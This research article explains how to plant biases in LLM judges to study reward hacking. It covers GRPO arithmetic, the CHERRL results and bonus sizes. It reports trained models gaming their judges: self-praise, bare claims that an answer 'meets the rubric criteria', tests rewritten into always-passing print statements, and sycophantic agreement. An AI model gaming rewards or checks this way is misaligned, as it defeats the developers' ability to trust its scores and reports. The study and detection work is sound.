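# How to choose a judge bias to plant in a reward-hacking testbed

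## What a planted judge flaw is for

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores another language model's answers. Developers use judges in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and gradually shifts towards the sort of answer that scores well. A simple program can score answers to arithmetic or coding tasks, but it can't decide whether medical advice is sound or a short story is good, so developers use a judge for tasks like these.

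Judges have biases. For example, a judge might give extra marks to an answer that ends by praising itself. A model trained against that judge can learn to add the praise without getting better at the task, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. To study it, some researchers now put a bias they chose into the judge, or knowingly leave one in, and watch how it affects the model during training. A bias used this way is a planted flaw. Many biases are useless for this purpose because of how the training works.

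### From rubric to reward

A judge often works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Of its seven items, two are essential (apply the standard formula, recommend a safe first dose), three are important, one is optional, and one is a "pitfall" that deducts marks if the answer doesn't warn about correcting the acidity too fast.

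In one version of the method, the judge marks each rubric item as satisfied or not, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The weights in this rubric total 5.3. An answer that applies the formula, names the dose, explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, and warns about haste, but skips everything else, earns 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 3.6, for a reward of about 0.68. In another version, which worked somewhat better in their tests, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. In both versions, the training algorithm receives only one number for each answer.

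The model in training goes by the name of policy, because in formal terms it is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers. The usual algorithm for updating it in this line of research is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 16 of them in the work of Gunjal and colleagues, and the judge scores them all. Each answer then gets an advantage:

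advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a policy writes four answers to one prompt, and answer B ends with a line praising itself. The table shows the advantages under a judge that ignores the line and under one that adds 0.5 to B's score for it.

| Answer | Reward, no bias | Advantage | Reward, with bias | Advantage |
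|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.41 | 0.2 | −1.26 |
| B (self-praise) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | +1.45 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.48 |
| D | 0.6 | +1.41 | 0.6 | +0.29 |

Without the bias, D gets all of the upward push. The bias cuts D's push to about a fifth of that and gives the strongest reinforcement to B, a middling answer. GRPO does not isolate the part of B that earned the reward, so everything in B becomes more likely. Over thousands of prompts, reinforcement accumulates on the self-praise because it recurs while the subject matter changes.

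Only differences within a group count. Had the judge added 0.5 to all four answers, the mean would have risen by 0.5 and every advantage would have stayed where it was. If all the answers in a group score the same, the advantages go to zero and the group teaches the policy nothing, however bad the answers were, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. A bias can therefore steer training only through groups in which some answers show the rewarded feature and others don't. (Some variants, among them one that *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes under the name Dr. GRPO, drop the division by the standard deviation. They still compare each answer with its own group.)

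### What counts as reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. It also proved that if the policy can be any probabilistic rule, a proxy is safe from hacking only when it or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Practically every judge is therefore hackable in principle, but whether a particular training run will hack a particular judge has to be tested.

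*Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds two requirements for a usable definition of reward hacking. The proxy reward must be reasonable to begin with, since a policy that goes wrong under a senseless reward hasn't hacked anything. The definition must also set a threshold of true reward below which a policy counts as hacking, because a policy can fall short of the best possible result without hacking.

For LLM judges, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as a sum:

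judge score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term is the amount the judge adds to an answer's score for features such as length, flattery or self-praise, and it varies from answer to answer. Noise is random variation in the judge's scoring. Reward hacking occurs when the average bias term rises during training while average true quality stalls or falls. By this definition, a policy whose answers become both better and more flattering is not hacking, or not yet. A judge that is equally lenient to every answer does not create reward hacking either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes the same point about measurement, that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole score curve by a constant, while a widening gap is the sign of hacking.

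*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of the bias term. One task asked for a derivation in statistical physics. A policy late in its training described a derivation instead of giving one. It said that the combinatorial count comes first and then the partition function, that the argument is factual, and that each section is clearly labeled. It ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer 1.000, and gave 0.648 to an answer from a differently trained policy that wrote out actual formulas. A keyword search flagged similar language in 75.2% of the first policy's answers. When the researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for bare claims of correctness or compliance, the policy's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404. By that measure, about half of the original score was due to bias.

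### Why accidental hacking is hard to study

Some developers deal with reward hacking by trying to avoid it. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, kept learned reward models out of its training on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training. In the final stage it used them for general tasks, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't show how a policy comes to exploit a flaw.

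Accidental cases are hard to learn from because nobody observes true quality, so researchers usually substitute a better judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against a weak judge and had a panel of three much stronger models grade the same answers. The weak judge's scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose far less and then levelled off. Among the rubric items for which a policy had newly gained credit, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. This is good evidence of hacking, but the panel is, in the paper's words, "not ground truth". In a further comparison, even after training with a strong judge, strong models that graded by the rubric preferred the trained policy, while strong models that graded without it preferred the untrained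 one. The experiment cannot determine which verdict reflects true quality.

Real judges also have many biases at once. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a rubric item that the whole panel rejected, and sorted them by cause. In 36.0% the answer had met only part of a compound requirement, in 34.6% the judge had accepted something the answer never stated, and in 29.4% it had matched the item too loosely. No cause dominated, and all three occurred in the same runs. The physics answer also combined several kinds of self-praise, for its length, factual accuracy, clear labels and compliance with the rubric, and its perfect score doesn't show which of them the judge rewarded.

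When nobody planted the flaw, it can also be hard to tell when its effects began. In November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone, and OpenAI found that use of the word "goblin" had risen 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. The company made that connection only some months and several models later, when GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it writes that "it may have started earlier" than November. OpenAI could not identify the starting point even though it had full access to its own training records and the bias can be found with a word search.

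### What planting the flaw supplies

When researchers plant a flaw in the judge, they know the cause of the reward hacking because they chose it. For comparison, they can train a second policy with a judge that lacks the flaw and hold everything else fixed.

They also get a reference for quality. In CHERRL, the testbed that Wang, Hao and colleagues built, the policy trains on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus for one chosen feature. The score without the bonus is the clean reward, and the total is the proxy reward. The difference between them is what the planted flaw contributed. The quality of the answers is less certain, because the clean reward is still an LLM judge's score and has that judge's own biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore treat it only as an "operational reference" for quality.

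Finally, a planted flaw lets researchers date the start of exploitation. Because they know which feature to look for, they can count it at every training step and see when it starts to rise sharply. Anyone who builds a detector for reward hacking can then check whether it flags the hacking at the right step, which would not have been possible in the goblin episode.

All this depends on the planted flaw being reliable, which means that the policy exploits it in run after run and that researchers can attribute the exploitation to that flaw alone and date its start. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, came close to this standard with a flaw in a coding task that involved no judge. They gave two small models write access to the function that tested their code, so a hack meant rewriting the tests, which was easy to distinguish from an honest solution. Both models went through the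 same sequence under each of five random seeds. For roughly the first 10 steps they rewrote the tests, but their own code still failed them. From then until about step 25 they mostly tried to solve the problems. After that they replaced the tests with print statements that always passed, and this behaviour soon dominated training.

Planted flaws in judges have produced hacking less reliably. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted four biases in each of two tasks, and no hacking appeared in two of the eight combinations. A researcher who wants to know how hacking starts, or whether a remedy stops it, learns very little from a run without hacking.

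Five properties determine whether a planted bias works. Effect size, consistency and discoverability determine whether the policy exploits the bias at all. Separation from genuine quality determines whether researchers can attribute the exploitation to the bias, and measurability determines whether they can tell when it began.

- Effect size: the bias must move the score by enough to change which answers in a group come out ahead. A judge that adds a hundredth of a point for a courteous sign-off fails if its score for one and the same answer wanders by a tenth from one reading to the next.
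- Consistency: the bias must pull in the same direction across prompts, and across judges if the experiment uses more than one. A taste for bullet points fails if the judge marks them up in a recipe and down in a letter of condolence.
- Discoverability: the policy must sometimes produce the target feature before anything rewards it, since training can reinforce only what the policy has already written. A bonus for answering in Latin verse would go unclaimed in almost any run. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, met a less fanciful case. Some judges accept a lone opening brace, or a bare claim to be correct, as the solution to a maths problem, but their small policy produced tricks of this sort in only 19 of 174,760 answers. In three runs where they did nothing to raise that rate, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.
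- Separation from genuine quality: the target feature must not itself make answers better, or exploiting the flaw and improving at the task will look alike. Length fails in medicine, where a longer reply often does contain more of the warnings a patient needs.
- Measurable exploitation: researchers must be able to count the feature in thousands of answers by one fixed rule. A set closing phrase passes, because a text search finds it. An air of confidence fails, because two readers will disagree about which answers have it, and so about the step at which it began to spread.

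## Adding a bias by reward bonus or judge prompt

Experimenters can bias a judge by adding a fixed number of points to its score whenever an answer shows the target feature, or by writing the preference into its instructions, for example by telling it to favour answers that end on a reassuring note. They set the size of the bias directly when they use a bonus, but they have to measure how much an instruction changes the scores.

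### A bonus on top of the clean reward

Wang and colleagues use a bonus in CHERRL. Two judges read every answer. One scores it against the task's rubric in the ordinary way, which gives the clean reward. The other checks for the target feature and returns b = 1 if it finds the feature and b = 0 if it doesn't. The policy trains on the sum:

proxy reward = clean reward + α·b

Here α is the bonus size, which was 0.5 in the main experiments. The clean reward runs from 0 to 1, so the bonus equals half the quality scale. An answer with the feature and a clean reward of 0.4 gets a proxy reward of 0.9, which is higher than the reward for an answer without the feature that the rubric judge scored at 0.8.

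Because the logs record the rubric score and the bonus separately, researchers can see how much each contributed to the reward for any answer at any training step. They can also change the target feature without changing the rest of the reward.

The clean reward can still include the rubric judge's existing bias toward the target feature. If that judge already scores self-praise 0.1 higher and the planted bonus is 0.5, the policy gains 0.6 by praising itself, and 0.1 of that gain will appear in the logs as quality.

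### What the gap between the two rewards measures

A plot of a CHERRL run shows the mean proxy reward and the mean clean reward over training, and the curves draw apart as the policy takes up the target feature. It is tempting to read the distance between them as lost quality, but the arithmetic rules this out. For the N answers at a given step:

gap = (1/N) Σ (proxy reward − clean reward) = (1/N) Σ α·b = α × prevalence

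The clean reward cancels in the subtraction, so the gap equals the bonus size, α, times the share of answers that earned the bonus. With α = 0.5, a gap of 0.1 means that 20% of answers earned the bonus, and the gap cannot exceed 0.5. Wang and colleagues use gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 in their rule for dating the start of hacking, which correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of answers earning the bonus.

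Two invented policies show why this matters. Both start from the same point and end with the feature in 80% of their answers.

| | Clean reward | Prevalence | Proxy reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both policies, start | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Policy A, end | 0.65 | 80% | 1.05 | 0.40 |
| Policy B, end | 0.35 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Policy A got better at the task and also picked up a habit that the proxy reward favors. Policy B got worse at the task while its proxy reward rose, so only B is hacking. The gap between proxy and clean reward is 0.40 for both policies, so a researcher has to look at the clean reward itself, or at some outside test, to tell them apart.

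Other studies, including *Rubric Dropout* and the panel comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, use "gap" to mean the difference between the training judge's scores and those of stronger judges. A growing gap in those studies is evidence that the training judge increasingly overrates the policy, while in CHERRL it is evidence only that the feature is spreading.

### The eight CHERRL settings

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO. Both judges were the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The tasks came from VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with checkable constraints, and HealthBench, a dataset of medical questions with rubrics. The researchers tried four biases on each dataset, one per run.

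| Bias | What earned the bonus | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Particular words or phrases | Exploited | Exploited |
| Self-praise | Remarks commending the answer | Exploited | Exploited |
| Format | A set structure for the whole answer | Exploited | Not exploited |
| Tone | Blessings and similar kind phrases | Not exploited | Exploited |

In the six successful runs, the proxy reward kept climbing while the clean reward flattened or fell. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run.

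A single row of the table can cover different features in the two columns. The lexical bias favoured "empower" and related words on VerInstruct, but closing lines like "feel free" on HealthBench. A difference between the columns can therefore come from the task or from the feature, and the design does not separate the two.

Tests outside the training loop measure how much quality the policies lost, which the gap could not measure. The VerInstruct policies were tested on IFBench, a separate benchmark for following instructions. The untrained model scored 31.7, and a policy trained on the clean reward alone scored 33.3. The policies trained with a biased reward all scored below the untrained model, at 27.3 for the lexical bias, 27.3 for the format bias, and 23.7 for the self-praise bias.

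Results on HealthBench were more mixed. Training on the clean reward alone raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policy with the lexical bias scored 44.4 and the one with the tone bias 43.2, both slightly better than the untrained model but without most of the gain from clean training. Self-praise lowered the score to 36.1. All three policies could be called "hacked", although the amount of damage differed considerably.

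General benchmarks were less sensitive. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares answers in pairs, the VerInstruct policy with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the comparing model happens to favor the behavior the policy learned. If so, an outside test detects a planted flaw only when its grader doesn't favor the same behavior.

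In the two failed runs, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, the proxy and clean rewards stayed close together throughout. By the identity above, this means that few answers received the bonus. The paper attributes this to the features being rare in those domains. People seldom end a reply to a formatting instruction with a blessing, or force a complex medical answer into a rigid template, so the policy hardly ever received the bonus and might have needed far more training to find it.

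Wang and colleagues offer this explanation as an untested conjecture for later work to check. It is plausible given Lyu and colleagues' findings on rare tricks. But the curves would also have been flat if the detecting judge had failed to recognize the feature, and each failure was observed in only one run.

Inability is a poor explanation, at least for the tone failure. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it produced the tone feature in 98.67% of 300 trials and the format feature in 66%. These rates don't measure how often the model produces the features unasked on these tasks. Sampling a few thousand answers from the untrained model and counting the features would give an estimate.

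### Writing the preference into the judge's prompt

Putting the bias in the judge prompt requires only one judge, which returns one score. Its prompt contains the usual rubric plus a sentence such as "Prefer answers that close by wishing the reader well". This is easy to set up and resembles how a real bias might enter a reward, through a carelessly worded rubric.

With a judge prompt, the experimenter doesn't control how many points the preference is worth, because "prefer" and "strongly prefer" don't specify a number. The judge may also apply the instruction unevenly, adding many points for a kind wish after advice about a fever and none after a tax calculation.

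The instruction can also affect parts of the score unrelated to the feature. A judge that has just read that warmth matters may rate a blunt answer as less clear or less complete. *PReMISE* (2026), a work on auditing rubrics, treats the judge and its rubric as one measuring instrument because changing the rubric changes how a fixed judge measures quality. In its example, a judge whose rubric asks for answers to be "helpful, factual, and clear" may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics.

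To recover the bias, researchers have to score each answer twice, with the instruction and without it. They need to do this for answers that lack the feature as well as for answers that have it. Suppose the scores for one answer, before and after someone adds a closing blessing, come out like this:

| | Judge without the instruction | Judge with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without the blessing | 0.60 | 0.55 |
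| Same answer with the blessing | 0.58 | 0.78 |

With the instruction, the judge scores the answer 0.78 with the blessing and 0.55 without it, so adding the blessing raises the score by 0.23. This difference matters in GRPO because a shift common to the whole group drops out. Rescoring only the answer with the blessing gives 0.78 − 0.58 = 0.20, which understates the bias because it misses the 0.05 that the instruction took off the plain answer. Without the instruction, adding the blessing lowered the score by 0.02, so the instruction changed the effect of the blessing by 0.25.

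The simple identity for the gap fails here too. If these scores were typical, the mean difference between the two judges would be −0.05 when no answer had the blessing and +0.20 when all of them did. The difference could also change while prevalence stayed the same, if the policy shifted towards topics where the instruction raised the judge's scores more.

Rescoring is also noisy. If a judge's scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of about 0.14, which would hide most biases in a single answer. Averaging the difference over 400 answers reduces the standard error to about 0.007. Researchers can therefore estimate the average bias quite precisely and still know little about its size for any particular answer.

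A compromise is to add the feature to the rubric as another weighted item, so that the judge only has to check whether the answer satisfies it. The sodium bicarbonate rubric described earlier had weights totalling 5.3, and the sample answer earned 3.6 of them, for a reward of 0.68. Adding an item for a closing blessing with weight 1.0 raises the total to 6.3. The same answer then scores 0.57 without the blessing and 0.73 with it. The feature is worth 1.0/6.3, or about 0.16, and every medical criterion loses about a sixth of its value. In a short rubric with weights totalling 2.0, the same item would be worth 0.33. The experimenter can calculate the feature's effect on the reward in advance, but it differs from prompt to prompt unless they rescale the weight for each rubric.

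### Training runs with an instructed judge

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest published test of instructed judges in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, while studying sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users when they shouldn't. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. A language model then wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasizing it and one favouring its opposite.

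The request for these rubrics did not mention agreement, but some of them favoured it. The social harmony rubric favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, another small open model, for 1,000 GRPO steps under each of the 40 rubrics and under a neutral judge. A separate grader, which had notes on whether each user's claim was valid, counted how often the trained models agreed inappropriately on a fixed set of more than 3,000 test messages. The rate averaged 39.88% under the emphasizing rubrics, 37.89% under the neutral judge and 36.93% under the opposing rubrics. For all 20 values, the emphasizing rubric produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite.

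So instructions to a judge do affect the policy, but the result is discouraging for planting a flaw this way. The 2.95-point difference is between two opposed rubrics. Compared with the neutral judge, emphasis added only about 2 points, and the researchers had selected those values for their likely effect.

The difference also varied considerably between values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 randomly drawn values, some rubrics raised agreement and others lowered it. A rubric about one thing had changed the policy's behaviour on another, in a direction the experimenters had not chosen.

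The effect grew gradually, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. Hacking had no obvious starting point. In five of the six successful CHERRL runs, by contrast, the incidence of the target feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset.

The difference in results may be due as much to the features as to the method of planting them, since agreement varies by degree while a stock closing line is either present or absent. The studies also used different policies, tasks and measures. Planting the same feature by reward bonus and by judge prompt in otherwise identical runs would settle the question, but no published study appears to have done this.

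*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tests a more arbitrary target. Its constitution, a document of rules for a model's character, included a preference for six cheeses common in America over six European ones and a general preference for America. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge checked each answer against the constitution, and its verdict supplied the reward for 60 steps of GRPO. After training, gpt-oss-20b almost always chose a favored cheese over a disfavored one, which it rarely did before.

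That looks like a planted preference taking hold, and it's an easy one to count. But the researchers had already trained the model on synthetic documents describing the same rules, and then on example answers that followed them. The policy came to the judge with the preference partly or wholly in place, so the result can't show how much the judge's instructions contributed. (The aim of the study was to see whether later training would erode the character, and for that purpose it made sense to teach it by every available means.)

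Nobody seems to have published the simplest version of the judge-prompt approach, in which researchers tell a single judge to favour one countable feature, train an ordinary policy against that judge, and rescore the answers without the instruction throughout training. There is therefore little evidence on whether a judge prompt can produce hacking as sharp as a reward bonus can.

### A prompted detector with a fixed price

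CHERRL combines the two routes. A prompt tells the detecting judge which feature to look for, and a formula sets how much that feature adds to the reward. The judge can still detect the feature inconsistently, but each mistake wrongly adds or withholds exactly α and leaves the rubric score unchanged.

The detector's mistakes change the incentive slightly. Suppose it flags 90% of the answers that have the feature and 5% of those that don't. Adding the feature then raises an answer's expected bonus by α × (0.90 − 0.05), which is 0.425 instead of 0.5. The gap ranges from 0.025 when no answer has the feature to 0.45 when all of them do. It is exactly α times the share of answers the detector flags, which only approximates the share that really have the feature. A policy could also learn to trigger the detector without adding the feature, since the bonus depends only on being flagged.

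For some features, a text-matching rule can replace the detecting judge. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a reward for agreeing with a planted wrong answer. The policy gets −1 if its reply contains a listed term of disagreement, such as "wrong" or "mistaken". Otherwise it gets +1 if the reply contains the wrong answer or a word such as "yes", "right" or "absolutely", and +0.2 if it contains neither. Under this rule, "Absolutely not" counts as agreement. A rule makes crude errors like this, but it makes them consistently, and anyone can find them by reading the rule.

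That reward also has no term for quality, so there is no clean reward to compare it with. The rule could easily supply b in CHERRL's formula.

The formula can also replace the judge's verdict instead of adding points to it. To check their method, Lyu and colleagues engineered a judge that accepted every maths answer lacking the required box around the result. The policy began to exploit this at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. This type of flaw gives a wrong answer the full reward but a right answer nothing extra, so the gap between the flawed and correct verdicts is the share of answers that are both unboxed and wrong. Unlike the gap in CHERRL, it shrinks if the policy's unboxed answers become more accurate, even when their number stays the same.

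## How large the effect must be

Whether a bias will steer training depends on how many points the target feature earns and how much the scores of the policy's answers to the same prompt vary. A bonus of 0.1 has a strong influence if those scores are all within a few hundredths of each other, and a weak one if they range from 0.2 to 0.9.

### Measuring a judge's reaction

When the bias isn't a fixed bonus, experimenters have to compare the judge's evaluations of answers with and without the feature, as in the blessing example. Some of the difference will be due to chance, because a judge may evaluate the same text differently the second time.

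Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract these chance changes. They tested seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Each judge read two answers to a question and picked the better one. The researchers sent every original prompt twice, then sent versions with an irrelevant cue, such as an invented citation or a claim that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. This gives two rates:

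consistency rate = share of verdicts that stay the same when the original prompt is repeated

robustness rate = share of verdicts that stay the same when the cue is added

The effect of the cue is the difference between them:

excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

Claude Haiku 5.5's results show why the subtraction is needed. The model changed 11% of its verdicts when a note identified one of the assistants as, for example, a refugee, but it also changed 9% when it read the same prompt again. The excess is 2 percentage points, which is not statistically significant.

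The excess can understate a bias, because chance sometimes reverses a change that the cue caused. Suppose a judge changes 10 verdicts in 100 by chance and a cue changes 20. Chance will reverse about 2 of those 20 and change about 8 of the other 80, so 26 verdicts will differ from the original. Subtracting the 10 chance changes leaves an excess of 16, although the cue changed 20. The excess never overstates the effect, provided chance changes are as common with the cue as without it.

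A permutation test checks whether an excess could be luck. If the cue has no effect, a prompt with the cue is equivalent to another repetition of the original, and it shouldn't matter which verdict carries which label. The test therefore shuffles the labels at random within each item 10,000 times, recomputing the excess after each shuffle. The p-value is essentially the share of shuffles that give an excess at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

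With enough prompts, this test also detects effects too small to matter. Of 88 combinations of a decision model and a cue, 81 had a significant excess. Lukassen and colleagues therefore set a smallest effect of interest of 0.05, or 5 verdicts in 100, and call an effect a bias only if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above that threshold. Of the 88 combinations, 43 passed. They describe the threshold as a judgement call, and repeat the count at 0.02 and 0.10.

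A large excess is not enough for a planted flaw, because it shows that verdicts changed but not in which direction. Emotional tone had one of the largest effects in the study, but it made the judges less likely to choose an answer. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the better of two answers 77 percentage points less often when that answer had an emotional tone. A policy trained against that judge would learn to avoid an emotional tone.

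The size of the effect also depends on which answer the experimenters add the feature to. The worse answer lost only 4 points from the same change of tone, since the judge rarely picked that answer anyway. Someone who tested only the worse answers would have concluded that tone hardly mattered.

### From verdicts to scores

In GRPO the judge usually supplies a score, and Lukassen and colleagues point out that a cue that never changes a verdict can still change a reward. For four of the cues, the typical decision model kept its verdict while its probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. The verdict changed about as often.

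For a judge that gives scores, the measure needs two averages over N answers:

mean shift = (1/N) Σ (score with the feature − score without it)

noise floor = (1/N) Σ |second score − first score|, for the same unchanged answer

Lukassen and colleagues use the same two measures for the decision models' probabilities. The median model had a noise floor of 0.003, and an emotional tone lowered an answer's probability by 0.27. The study did not test judges that score one answer at a time, so experimenters should measure both quantities for their own judge.

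The permutation test is easy to adapt. For each answer, a program randomly decides whether to swap two scores, the one given with the feature and the repeated one given without it. It then recomputes the average difference across all answers.

A mean shift smaller than the noise floor can still be real, but it will be hard to see in any single score.

The margin of 5 in 100 is a count of verdicts, so it does not carry over to scores. A margin for scores has to be based on how a given number of points affects training.

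### What the points are worth in training

In an invented group of eight answers to one prompt, the clean scores are 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. One of the two answers that scored 0.5 has the target feature. Without a bonus, its advantage is zero because its score equals the group mean. The table shows what happens as the bonus grows.

| Bonus size (α) | Advantage of the answer with the feature | Advantage of the best answer (0.7) | Difference between best and worst answers |
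|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.53 | 3.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 1.38 | 2.95 |
| 0.3 | 1.56 | 0.96 | 2.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.63 | 1.82 |
| 1.0 | 2.32 | 0.20 | 1.06 |

(The standard deviation here is the sample version, which divides by 7. Dividing by 8, the convention in the earlier table of four answers, would make every advantage about 7% larger.)

With a bonus of α = 0.1, the answer with the feature gets some reinforcement, but the best answers get more. Above 0.2, it has the highest reward in the group. Raising the bonus from 0.1 to 0.3 more than doubles the answer's advantage, but raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 increases the advantage by only a sixth. The advantage cannot exceed about 2.47, however large the bonus.

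The ceiling exists because the bonus raises the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. If s is the standard deviation of the clean scores, 0.131 in this group, then:

advantage = (7/8) × (α/s) / √(1 + (α/s)²/8)

The bonus appears only in the ratio α/s, so its effect depends on its size relative to the spread of clean scores within a group. If the clean scores were half as far apart, a bonus of 0.1 would have the same effect as a bonus of 0.2 has at the original spread.

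The ceiling rises with the size of the group. If only one of n answers has the feature, the ceiling is (n − 1)/√n, which is 3.75 for a group of 16. The ceiling falls as more answers in the group have the feature. When four of eight answers have it, their average advantage cannot exceed 0.94.

This limit may help protect against hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three training algorithms and finds GRPO the most consistently resistant to hacking, which it attributes to normalization diluting extreme rewards. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so it has no such limit. In the example, its advantage would be 7/8 of the bonus at every size, so doubling α would always double the advantage.

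Normalization has the opposite effect when the clean scores are tied. If all eight answers had a clean score of 0.5, a bonus of 0.001 would give the answer with the feature the full advantage of 2.47. *EFRame* (2025) warns that when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, minor rewards for things like length dominate the advantage. *GDPO* (2026) gives an example with two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, in which total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. A judge that gives only coarse marks will produce many ties, so even a weak bias may be enough.

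The average spread of scores within groups can mislead if some groups are tied and others are wide. Experimenters can check by sampling groups of answers from the untrained policy, scoring them with the clean judge and looking at the distribution of s, the standard deviation within each group. Noise in the judge's scores also raises s, so the same bias has a weaker effect when the judge is noisy.

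The feature's influence on training also depends on how often it appears. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the parts of a reward are uncorrelated and the group is very large, each part's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. A bonus of α earned by a share p of answers has a standard deviation of α√(p(1 − p)).

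The same bonus goes from a minor influence on training to the dominant one as the feature spreads. For example, if α = 0.5 and clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.12, the bonus's correlation with the advantage is 0.38 when 1% of answers have the feature and 0.90 when half of them do. The clean score's correlation with the advantage falls from 0.92 to 0.43.

These calculations suggest that the smallest effect of interest for training is a mean shift of one standard deviation of the clean scores within a group. In the eight-answer example, a shift of that size gives an advantage of 0.82, a third of the ceiling. Like the margin of 5 verdicts in 100, this one is a judgement call, and a smaller effect could still work over a long run.

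Passing it doesn't guarantee that the policy will exploit the bias. In four runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy adopted the trick that the judge accepted less often (for example, 61% of the time rather than 90%), because it already produced that trick several times as often as the other.

### Three bonus sizes in CHERRL

Wang and colleagues repeated two of their CHERRL experiments with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. One experiment used the lexical bias on HealthBench, and the other used the format bias, which rewarded a fixed three-part structure, on VerInstruct. The table gives the training step at which each event occurred.

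| Bonus size (α) | HealthBench lexical: onset | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 60% | VerInstruct format: onset | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 139 | 168 | 316 | 171 | 311 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 93 | 111 | 301 | 171 | 311 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 80 | 100 | 262 | 169 | 312 |

On HealthBench, a larger bonus clearly sped up the hacking, but with diminishing returns. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 brought the onset forward by 42 steps, and doubling it to 1.0 brought the onset forward by only 21 more. If the time to onset had been inversely proportional to the bonus, it would have fallen from 133 steps to 80 and then to 40. The spread after onset followed a similar pattern, with prevalence taking 29 steps to climb from 20% to 60% at the smallest bonus, 18 at the middle one and 20 at the largest.

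The format runs are harder to interpret. Onset came 54 steps earlier at α = 1.0 than at 0.3, but prevalence rose at nearly the same pace in all three runs. If the policy behaved the same way each time, the 54-step difference may come from how Wang and colleagues date onset.

Their rule requires the gap between the proxy and clean rewards to pass a threshold and the feature to be common enough among high-scoring answers. Since the gap is α times prevalence, a threshold of 0.08 corresponds to a prevalence of 27% at α = 0.3, 16% at 0.5 and 8% at 1.0. With fixed thresholds, a larger bonus would produce an earlier onset even if the policy wrote exactly the same answers. The paper gives the thresholds for α = 0.5 and does not state whether the researchers rescaled them for the other two values.

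The HealthBench runs suggest that they did. At α = 0.3, the strictest fixed threshold, 0.12, would have required a prevalence of 40%, which the policy reached at step 151, ten steps after the latest onset under any of the thresholds. This inference is tentative because the judge that awards the bonus may flag answers that the text rule for counting prevalence misses, and because the run at α = 1.0, where onset came ten steps before 20% prevalence, fits fixed thresholds somewhat better.

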